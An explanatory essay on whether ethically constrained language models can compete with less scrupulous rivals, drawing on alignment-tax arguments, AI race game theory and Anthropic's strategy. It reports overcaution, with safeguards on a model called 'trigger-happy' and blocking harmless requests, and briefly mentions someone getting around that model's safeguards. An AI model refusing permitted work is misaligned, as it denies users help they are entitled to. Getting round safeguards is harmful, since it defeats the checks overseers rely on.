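# Whether ethically constrained language models can compete with less scrupulous ones

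## What a morally acceptable model would be, and the argument against waiting for one

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Critics object to how companies gather training text, what the models will help people do, and the decision to sell some of them at all. An ethically constrained model is one whose maker has limited its training data, behaviour or release for moral reasons, even though the limits may put the maker at a disadvantage. A less scrupulous model is a rival that lacks one or more of those limits. A common argument is that the constrained model will be the worse product, so users will not wait for it. Politicians and technology executives have used versions of this argument against proposals to make developers pay for training text or ask permission to use it.

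### How developers make a model, and where they can hold back

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text from across the internet. The model then learns to predict text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers show it worked examples, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. They also build safeguards around the finished model, which are filters and monitors that block or redirect some requests. Finally, they decide whether to keep the model on their own computers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during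 training) anyone can download, run and modify. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A limit on training data applies from the start, when the developer chooses only text that is out of copyright, openly licensed, or paid for. Willison's *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (2026) describes a small example, which Trip Venturella trained from scratch on 28,035 British books published between 1837 and 1899, about 2.93 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a larger one, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English written before 1931, the current cutoff for American copyright. Talkie's developers followed the same rule in post-training, taking example instructions and answers from reference works of the same period. This matters because developers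 often train one model on the outputs of another, so a company could clear the rights to all its pretraining text and then post-train on answers from a model whose maker had cleared nothing.

Developers limit a model's behaviour mostly through post-training and safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude using a long statement of values that it calls a constitution. Willison reports that the company published it in full in 2026. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, compare it with other companies' rules. Claude's constitution combines a few "hard constraints" with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models raise or lower the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI's policy puts more weight on the user's control. Some developers also remove dangerous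 knowledge from the text before pretraining. This is a different filter from honouring copyright, which depends on who owns the text rather than what it teaches, and plenty of text would pass only one of the two.

A developer can also finish a model and hold it back, or sell it only under certain conditions. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies tested new models in 2025, could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A developer can also turn down a customer after the model is finished. A company that refuses a surveillance contract, for example, loses the sale, but its model is no less capable.

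A company can accept one of these limits and ignore the others, so "ethical model" can mean different things. Claude has some of the most explicit limits on behaviour of any model, but *Large Language Models and Scraping*, a page of advice on a Wellesley College website, lists it among the products to avoid because of how the big companies collect text. According to the page, their automated programs ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states what such programs may fetch, and load small sites with traffic that the owners pay for.

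Not everyone agrees that this is what is wrong with generative models. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, rejects most of the usual objections to them. Bowman argues that copyright infringement may be illegal, but it is hard to say whom it harms, and copyright itself does a good deal of harm. Bowman also argues that using electricity is not wrong, and accepts only the objection that the AI industry is gathering power at workers' expense and using it harmfully. On that view, a model trained entirely on licensed text but sold by the same companies would fix very little, though it would fix a lot on the Wellesley page's view. How much capability, time or sales a developer loses to each limit is a separate question, and measurements of those losses hold whoever is right about the ethics.

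### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A moral constraint on how a developer trains, tunes or sells a model makes the product worse.
2. Users choose between models by quality and price, and not by the ethics of the maker.
3. What the constrained developer withholds, a less scrupulous rival will supply.
4. So users will not wait for the constrained model. They will use the rival's.

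The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold. If the constraint has no downside for users, they have no reason to leave. If enough users care how a company behaves, some will stay with a weaker product. If no rival steps in, users must wait or do without.

People who use the argument in public tend to assert the first and third premises and leave out the users. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) quotes President Trump saying that paying for every article or book is "not doable" and that "China's not doing it". IBTimes UK's *Ex-Meta Executive Says Requiring Artist Consent to Train AI Could 'Kill'* quotes the former Meta executive Nick Clegg saying that if Britain alone required developers to ask permission first, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". Neither remark includes a measurement, and both are about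 a country acting alone, which leaves open what would happen if its competitors accepted the same rule.

Hendrycks (2023) makes a more general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second system will do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. Hendrycks expects that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

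### What "worse" can mean

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes how well a system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can be built. Refusals should be measured separately, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

| "Worse" as | Where it might come from | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test scores | Less or older training text; side effects of post-training | Two models alike in everything but the constraint, on the same tests |
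| More refusals | Post-training and safeguards | The share of harmless requests that the model turns down |
| Later arrival | Safety testing, extra training, negotiations over rights | Release dates, and what users did during the gap |
| Higher price | Licence fees, extra computing | The cost of a finished task, compared with the rival's |

How well a model competes in one respect is weak evidence of how well it competes in others. A model can match its rival on every test and still irritate people by refusing harmless requests. Correct refusals complicate the comparison further, because someone who wants help with a fraud will, by design, find the constrained model less useful.

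How much each defect matters depends on how AI develops. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves so abruptly that the first project to finish wins everything, and a system twice as capable at half the price loses because it arrives 100 days late. In another, AI spreads through the economy over decades, and lateness matters little compared with performance and cost. A developer that delays a release by three months might therefore lose everything in the first scenario and almost nothing in the second.

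LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax, which researchers also call the safety tax, as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance involved in making sure that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it behaves as it should), compared with building an unaligned alternative. In the narrower sense that bears on product quality, the tax is the capability a model loses through training for acceptable behaviour. It does not include what a developer gives up by using only permitted text. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, two writers on AI risk.

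The alignment tax has two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, so the argument against waiting fails at its first step. With a total tax ("Max Tax" on LessWrong), alignment eliminates all performance. People then choose between an unaligned system and none, and there is no acceptable model to wait for. The argument applies between these extremes, where an acceptable model is possible but somewhat worse. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes that zero is the lowest possible tax, because alignment training might make a model more useful.

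Drawing on experience at OpenAI, Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, development expense, and time to deployment, much as Kokotajlo divides competitiveness. The steps that turned the base model GPT-3 into one that followed instructions took about nine months, and Leike put a later repetition at three. Leike also proposes converting lost performance into money by estimating how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If the developer must run it twice on every task and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra).

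### Why buyers might not care

Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Leike cites DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and were more widely used. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

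Such a buyer leaves out what economists call externalities, the harms and benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and the seller. When a company trains on a novelist's books without asking, or its programs run up a small website's bills, the subscriber gets better answers while the novelist and the site's owner are harmed. The price stays the same even if the subscriber knows all this and disapproves.

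*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), a personal blog post by someone who thinks AI is both useful and unethical, compares it with long-haul flights, which people were already hooked on by the time they understood what jet emissions do to the climate. The writer doesn't expect people to give up AI any more than smoking, and so accepts something close to the prediction. But the post rejects the claim that it is too late to act, pointing out that societies got rid of lead in petrol and asbestos in walls despite opposition from those who profited.

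### What a rival would do anyway

If the prediction is right, a developer who keeps the constraint changes nothing. Concluding that developers may therefore drop it requires a further moral premise, that a developer does no wrong by supplying what a rival would have supplied anyway. Market share figures cannot establish that premise. The legal scholar Matthew Sag makes a similar distinction in law. Sag holds that developers could not have trained the leading models on public-domain and licensed text alone, but adds that this does not settle whether using other text was fair use, the American exception to copyright.

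The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is much older than language models. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 English essay, describes a scientist who wishes that nobody would develop chemical weapons but accepts a job doing so because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover allows that the scientist may be right about this, but the total consequences of accepting could still be worse than those of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other candidate might never have done. Refusing on principle may also slightly influence what colleagues think respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something influences how many others join them, as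 in a run on a currency.

These side effects may well favour taking the job in some cases, such as Glover's example of an obscure scientist with a large family and hardly any chance of other work. Many people would say that the scientist should still refuse, much as a vegan refuses meat that others will go on eating. Glover is doubtful, and suspects that this view can put avoiding personal wrongdoing above the people harmed by the refusal. On a related point about fairness, Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes on the essay, replies that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it adds to nobody else's burden.

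For a developer, the excuse also requires the rival's product to be as good and to arrive as soon. If the rival is a year behind, refusing to build a dangerous feature delays it by a year. A leading AI company is also far better known than Glover's obscure scientist. Glover remarks that it could matter a great deal if someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell acted differently from the crowd, and competitors watch the few companies that can afford to build a leading model at least as closely as people watched Russell.

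## The view that a constrained model loses to its rivals

This view is about what happens to a company that acts on moral criticism while its less scrupulous rivals carry on as before, so people can hold it and still accept every criticism of those rivals. Suppose two companies sell almost identical models at the same price. One of them then retrains without any text it lacks permission to use, and its model gets slightly worse. Its business customers can switch with little trouble, as Leike pointed out, and have no reason to pay the same price for a worse model. The rival can spend the revenue it gains on more chips for its next model. Researchers would rather work on the best system available, and investors would rather own part of it, so a small lead can grow into a large one. The sums are large, with OpenAI reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026,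 according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The harm to the authors whose text the rival used is an externality, so it doesn't offset the rival's advantage.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be wicked. The constrained company's managers may be sure that they are right and still have to choose between dropping the constraint and shrinking. The International AI Safety Report also treats competitive pressure as a reason developers might spend less on testing and reducing risk. The strength of that pressure is still hard to measure. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) write in *To regulate or not* that there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race", which is why they and others have turned to game theory. Their results depend on assumptions that need checking against the market.

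### A race in which the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes the simplest of these games. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.2 to its score and accepts a 20% chance of disaster if it wins.

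A team that succeeds gets 1, and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A disaster gives every team 0. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, the gaps between teams tend to be large, but the most any team can gain by cutting safety is always one point.

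Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and enmity is 1. If both choose total safety, A scores −0.2, B scores −0.5, and A wins. B can overtake by cutting its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to −0.1. A can retake the lead by cutting to 0.85, and B can respond by cutting to 0.5. The cuts stop only when B has no precautions left and scores 0.5. A can match that score with a safety of 0.3, and it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

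The general rule is that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake, B must accept a safety lower than A's by the whole of A's lead, Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to B, while letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and at that point B gives up. If the enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6, because B no longer minds losing enough to run such a risk. Stretching both firms' capabilities shows what happens when capability counts for more:

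| Highest possible capability (µ) | A | B | A's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

With µ at 4, A scores 2.2 with total safety, and B can't get above 2.0 however reckless it is.

B never wins in these cases. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always comes first, because it gives up as much safety as it has to. So the game supports the claim that the leader loses only if it keeps its constraint while a rival is close behind, which is slightly different from the claim that the constrained firm loses. For example, if A insists on total safety when µ is 1, B can win with a safety level just under 0.7.

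If A refuses, and B knows this and cuts no more than necessary, the chance of disaster is a little over 30%, less than half of what it is when A competes. Armstrong and colleagues work out only the equilibrium, in which each team does the best it can for itself given what the others do, and A would rather win at a 70% risk than lose. But anyone who wants to avoid a disaster and doesn't care which firm succeeds should want A to refuse. By the same arithmetic, this stops being true once A is well ahead, at a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 1.

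More information makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each one weighs two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut raises the team's chance of winning, a gain of *se*/µ per unit cut, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 1/*n* per unit cut with *n* teams. These balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, every team chooses total safety. Two teams with µ and enmity both at 1 choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. When both capabilities are public, the chance averages 67% over all possible draws. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. AI companies compare test scores in public, so their situation is closer to the more dangerous case, where capabilities are public.

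If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. If µ is high enough, extra teams can then make a disaster less likely, because a weak and reckless team will rarely come first among many.

The game understates the pressure on a constrained developer in one respect. Teams in the game take precautions only because a disaster would destroy the winner's own prize. Otherwise, no team would have a reason to choose a safety above zero, whatever the value of µ. Training on a novelist's books without asking leaves the company's own prize intact, so the view is stronger for limits on training data than for precautions against accidents that would ruin the developer too.

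### When unsafe developers spread

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs, over many races, and tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. Safe developers lose some of their payoff in every round of development and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that loss and, in the main example, move 1.5 times as fast. They may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, and in any round someone may find them out, in which case they earn nothing for that round. A third type starts safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Whoever finishes a round first earns a small benefit, and whoever finishes the last round first wins a large prize.

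In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose that unsafe developers have a 60% chance of a setback, and that two safe developers racing each other have an expected gain of 1 each. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only 40% of the time, so each can expect 0.6, which is worse for both. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so it can expect 1.2, while the safe one gets next to nothing. A developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its opponent does, and unsafe developers take over, although all of them would have been better off in a population of safe ones.

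At that speed, this mismatch arises whenever the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. (For an unsafe speed of *v*, the limits are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*).) Above 78%, safe developers spread without any help. Below 33%, speed is better for the developers as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do more harm than good. But they measure social welfare by the average payoff of the developers in the race. That average leaves out authors, so it is a poor guide to whether a company should have taken their books.

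A long race reverses the result. In the paper's example, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings a benefit of 4. The prize is worth 100 a round if the race lasts 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round if it lasts a million, so in the longer race nearly all of a developer's gains come from the per-round benefit. With the same 60% chance of a setback, safe developers and copiers, who begin safe and then copy their opponents, now do better than unsafe ones. Unsafe developers stay rare as long as either setbacks or discovery is likely enough. If discovery is unlikely, copiers withstand competition from unsafe developers better than unconditionally safe developers do, which suggests that a company may do better by keeping its constraint only while its rivals keep theirs. In some long races, developers are more cautious than is good for them as a group.

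### How large a lead has to be

Both of these games fix the trade-off between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets it vary. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and a more capable system may take more work to make safe. The parameter θ measures the strength of that effect, so a high θ means a large safety tax. θ can also be zero or negative if only safe systems perform well by the market's standards. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. In the base case, any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner. This is closer to the present market, in which people use several companies' models at once.

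Here, a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so the better system doesn't always win. If a constraint cuts the performance of one of two equal developers by 10%, its chance of winning drops from 50% to about 47%. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, a developer that scores even slightly below a rival always loses.

The same formulas can test whether small leads keep growing, if the chance of winning stands for a share of customers. Suppose that two companies each fund their next system from customer revenue, and that one always puts a tenth of its computing power into safety while the other puts in none. If performance grows with the square root of computing power, as in the illustration that Jensen and colleagues use, the careful company's performance falls to about 95% of its rival's in the first generation and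 gradually settles at 90%, which leaves it with 47% of the customers. If performance grows in direct proportion to computing power, the careful company loses another tenth of its relative performance with every generation, until it has almost no customers left. So whether a small handicap keeps growing depends on how quickly the returns to extra computing power diminish.

Jensen and colleagues are mainly interested in what a government or a chip supplier could do by changing the price of computing power. If the price falls for everyone, developers spend more on both performance and safety, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. When both grow with the square root of computing power, θ = 1 is the threshold above which more computing power makes a disaster more likely. Doubling everyone's computing power lowers the odds that a given developer avoids a disaster by about 29% if θ is 2,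 and raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can achieve any desired level of safety. Its competitors can barely compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. A small subsidy can reduce safety, because a developer that is only slightly ahead still has to spend on performance to keep its lead. Helping a weaker developer catch up also tends to reduce safety when the safety tax is large, since evenly matched developers have the most reason to cut corners on safety.

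In Jensen and colleagues' game, the effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. They count a developer as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely.

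### "You can't do safety from second place"

Some people who worry about these pressures conclude that a careful company has to be in front, and Anthropic said so bluntly in autumn 2026. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord fits on one page and asks each company for four levels of checks, two of which involve an evaluator from outside and a committee of independent directors. Basu reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

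The remark "you can't do safety from second place" came after the signing. It appears in a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who does investigative work on AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list without saying who at the company made the remark or what else they said. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, in a long reply to Calvin, agreed that Anthropic could have handled this one better but defended the strategy behind it, which the company calls a "race to the top". The idea is that Anthropic raises the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. Amodei pointed to choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety.

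*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why someone worried about AI would build it. The risks depend on how developers train, test and restrict their systems, so if several companies can build powerful AI anyway, it matters a great deal how each of them does it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique, grants that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

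This is a reasonable case for being *near* the frontier. Rivals have little reason to copy a company with no customers, and legislators have little reason to consult it. But a company in second or third place can still publish its methods, lobby for a law, and show that a safeguard doesn't drive customers away. If only the leading company could be safe, all the others would have to race for the lead before they could be careful. Firms A and B could each use that reasoning to justify every cut they make to safety.

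Critics of Anthropic say it is doing this. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes an accusation that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". Anthropic may once have planned instead to work on safety while deliberately staying in second place. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a post whose author claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models.

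The size of the lead matters more than who holds it. According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to make AI safe. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month if present trends continue. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a small lead adds very little safety, and in Jensen and colleagues' game, a small advantage can leave everyone worse off. Neither game can refute Amodei, because both leave out the possibility that a firm changes its rivals' behaviour by example or by getting a law passed, or that firms agree on a pace. But both count against the simpler hope that a careful company will be free to slow down once it is ahead.

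### Repeat customers

How much of this applies to companies selling chatbots and coding tools depends partly on whether any company can win permanently. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team finishes first. That assumption suits people who expect an AI to improve itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and most of the argument about Anthropic is between people who take this possibility seriously. But the assumption fits the subscription business poorly. Because switching is easy, a customer who leaves for a slightly better model can come back six months later for the same reason. A company that relies on monthly revenue is closer to the long race of Han and colleagues, in which safe developers do well as long as careless ones eventually suffer for their carelessness.

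The assumption that safety imposes a fixed disadvantage also fits language models badly, because developers can choose among constraints with very different effects. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons should inconvenience very few paying customers, whereas leaving all unlicensed text out of training could affect almost everything a model does. Licence fees cost money but may not reduce capability at all. Even in fierce competition, a developer may therefore be able to keep the constraints that put it at less of a disadvantage. The view that constrained models lose is most convincing for constraints that make a model worse at what most customers use it for.

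The assumption that buyers don't care about ethics is the most realistic of the three, but customers do care about harms that reach them. A company whose model leaks a client's files or invents figures in a report may well lose the contract, and setbacks of this kind keep unsafe developers rare in a long race. Repeat business therefore gives a developer a selfish reason to keep the constraints that protect its customers. The developer has no such reason to protect a novelist whose books went into the training data, unless customers will pay to protect strangers or a court makes the company pay.

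## The view that constraint makes a better product

Suppose a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks how to cancel a booking. If the chatbot invents a right to a refund, the agency must pay up or argue with an angry customer. If it offers unqualified legal advice, the agency may face a penalty. The agency therefore wants a model that follows instructions, admits what it doesn't know and never misleads a customer, and a moral critic would ask for much the same. Leike's point that customers can easily switch suppliers helps the constrained developer here, because the agency can replace a model for being careless as easily as for being slow.

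Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expects the market to reward safe AI. "No one says 'we want a less safe product'," she says in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Journalists disagree about what Anthropic's customers are paying for. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, writes that the company's emphasis on safety helped it win over big business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers keep paying premium prices "despite the backlash over cost and restrictions", which suggests they put up with the restrictions because the models are good.

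### A negative alignment tax

The argument that the alignment tax can be negative starts from the fact that a model is a poor product after pretraining alone. It only continues text, so it may respond to a question with several more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers fix this in post-training, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that this training makes a model smarter. He compares the pretrained model to a brilliant person whom nobody can understand, and says that post-training "unhobbles" it.

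Leike measures the alignment tax in computing power, and by this measure the tax can also be negative. If the untrained model needs two attempts at a task that the trained one gets right the first time, the trained model uses half the computing power, and the tax is −50%.

Alignment methods can also make development cheaper. In constitutional AI, the method behind Claude's constitution, a model judges pairs of answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements as training data. Amodei says this reduces the need for human ratings and gets more value out of each one.

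All of this compares a trained model with an untrained one, which hardly anybody would want to buy. Someone deciding whether to wait for an ethically constrained model will compare it with a rival's finished product. The less scrupulous rival has just as much reason to teach its model to follow instructions, so it gets the same benefit. The two companies differ in the extra things the constrained one does, such as refusing to help with a fraud or leaving out unlicensed books. Post-training as a whole can make a product better even if every one of those extras makes it worse.

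Some extras might still pay for themselves, most likely honesty. Amodei points out that human raters reward the answer they prefer after a brief look, which may not be what they want in the long term. A hurried rater may well choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. A developer that pays for more careful checking could get a model that is more honest and more useful, although customers might take months to notice.

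The realistic hope for refusals is that they barely reduce a model's commercial appeal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei expects to stop models from helping with biological weapons without hurting their commercial prospects, because the dangerous tasks are so few. Safeguards are hard to keep that narrow in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more dangerous Mythos model with added safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found it considerably better than almost any other public model. But Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", and the company's head of product management accepted that they would block some harmless requests at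 first. So a heavily constrained model can be among the best on the market, though Fable's quality probably owed little to its safeguards.

### When firms pay for their own accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes how much a company will invest in safety to avoid accidents. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, build it into their services. The model lowers each firm's costs but also causes accidents, which damage the firm's reputation or bring penalties. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much data to add for its own version of the model, and then decides how much to sell.

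Accidents become rarer as safety data grows. A firm's cost per sale is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and *n* is the amount of useful safety data. The exponent β measures how quickly that data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the preventable cost. The firm's own data counts in full towards *n*, while the provider's counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's business.

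A safer firm has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. How many it takes depends on how similar the products are, which Tsoy measures by a substitutability γ between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). With two firms, the first one's sales per consumer are

*q*₁ = (2 − γ − 2*c*₁ + γ*c*₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two firms' unit costs, including what they pay for each use of the model. Its profit per consumer is *q*₁², before it pays for its safety work and any flat subscription.

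At γ = 0.5 the denominator is 3.75. If both firms have unit costs of 0.5, each sells (1.5 − 1 + 0.25)/3.75 = 0.2 and earns 0.2² = 0.040. If one cuts its cost to 0.4 by operating more safely, it sells 0.253 and earns about 0.064. Its rival's sales fall to 0.187 and its profit to about 0.035. The same formula gives the profits when both firms improve:

| Profit per consumer | Rival's unit cost is 0.5 | Rival's unit cost is 0.4 |
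|---|---|---|
| Firm's unit cost is 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Firm's unit cost is 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.058 |

A firm that improves alone gains 0.024 before costs, but 0.005 of that comes out of its rival's profit, so the two firms together gain only 0.019. If the safety work costs 0.020 per consumer, the firms would jointly earn more without it, yet each will still choose to do it. A firm that does the work alone earns 0.044 instead of 0.040. If its rival has already done the work, it earns 0.038 by doing the same and 0.035 otherwise. So both firms do the work and earn slightly less than before, while their customers get a safer service and the price drops from 0.70 to 0.64. Rivalry made each team more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but it makes each firm more careful here because a careless firm pays for its own accidents.

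Tsoy finds that, in general, competition leads the buying firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With two firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, each firm collects about 15% more safety data than the profit-maximising amount, but about 13% less than would be best if consumers' gains from lower prices also counted. Two firms always spend less than this higher standard, and at this level of similarity it takes at least eight firms to exceed it.

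But more competition can also reduce safety, because it lowers each firm's sales and profits, and a firm that sells less gains less from making its product safer. With two firms, making their products more alike lowers safety spending until γ reaches two thirds, and raises it after that. Adding more firms lowers the amount each would choose on its own to spend on safety.

In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears no accident costs, so it profits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model. If it charges a flat subscription and has as much bargaining power as each firm, it keeps half the value its safety work creates for them but pays the full cost. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they don't, because each one negotiates separately. As long as the firms still add their own safety data, they make up for the provider's shortfall, at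 greater cost. Once the provider is doing all the safety work, any shortfall leaves the model less safe. Having more customers helps, because the same data benefits every firm. Firms that use an open-weight model instead generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider is improving it for all of them.

So Tsoy's most encouraging result is about companies like the travel agency, and the discouraging one is about companies like Anthropic, which decide how to train the model. But real providers do have something of their own to lose. In June 2026, after someone apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its best products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had to disable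 both models for all its customers to comply.

Tsoy's model covers only accidents that the buyers pay for and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. For example, a travel agency loses no bookings if the language model behind its chatbot helps a stranger make a pathogen. Tsoy also assumes that each firm has already chosen the balance of safety and usefulness that minimises its costs, and that more data only helps it hit that balance more exactly. Under these assumptions, extra safety can't make a language model less useful. Tsoy's model also can't represent a firm that turns down profitable but harmful work on principle.

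### The race to the top

Dario Amodei trusts the market less than Daniela Amodei does. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected the market to deliver AI's benefits on its own but was unsure whether it would deal with the risks. His plan for the risks is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic pushes other companies "to do the right thing by setting an example".

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic paid for a team to work on it for several years when it had no commercial use, and published the results. New recruits often named interpretability as a reason for joining, and Amodei encouraged them to say so to the companies they had turned down. Rivals then set up their own teams, some because the idea inspired them and others because they didn't want to look less responsible. Anthropic lost an advantage in hiring and had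 to find another way to stand out, which would start the process again. Amodei calls it "the best news ever" when other companies join in, because the aim is to change everyone's incentives rather than to be the one good company.

Amodei gives two more examples. The first is the "model spec" OpenAI published, a document setting out how its models should behave. He thinks it has a lot in common with constitutional AI and that Anthropic could learn from parts of it. The second is the responsible scaling policy, which sorts models into levels of risk and requires stricter security and safeguards at each higher level, much as laboratories do for dangerous germs. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to publish one and that the others all followed within a few months, though he acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows their lead.

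If this works, it avoids the main difficulty in the argument against waiting. In Jensen and colleagues' game, a developer that falls behind an equal rival by accepting a constraint regains an even chance of winning once the rival accepts it too. A shared constraint puts no developer behind, even if it makes every model slightly worse. The leading firm is at a disadvantage only until the others adopt its standards.

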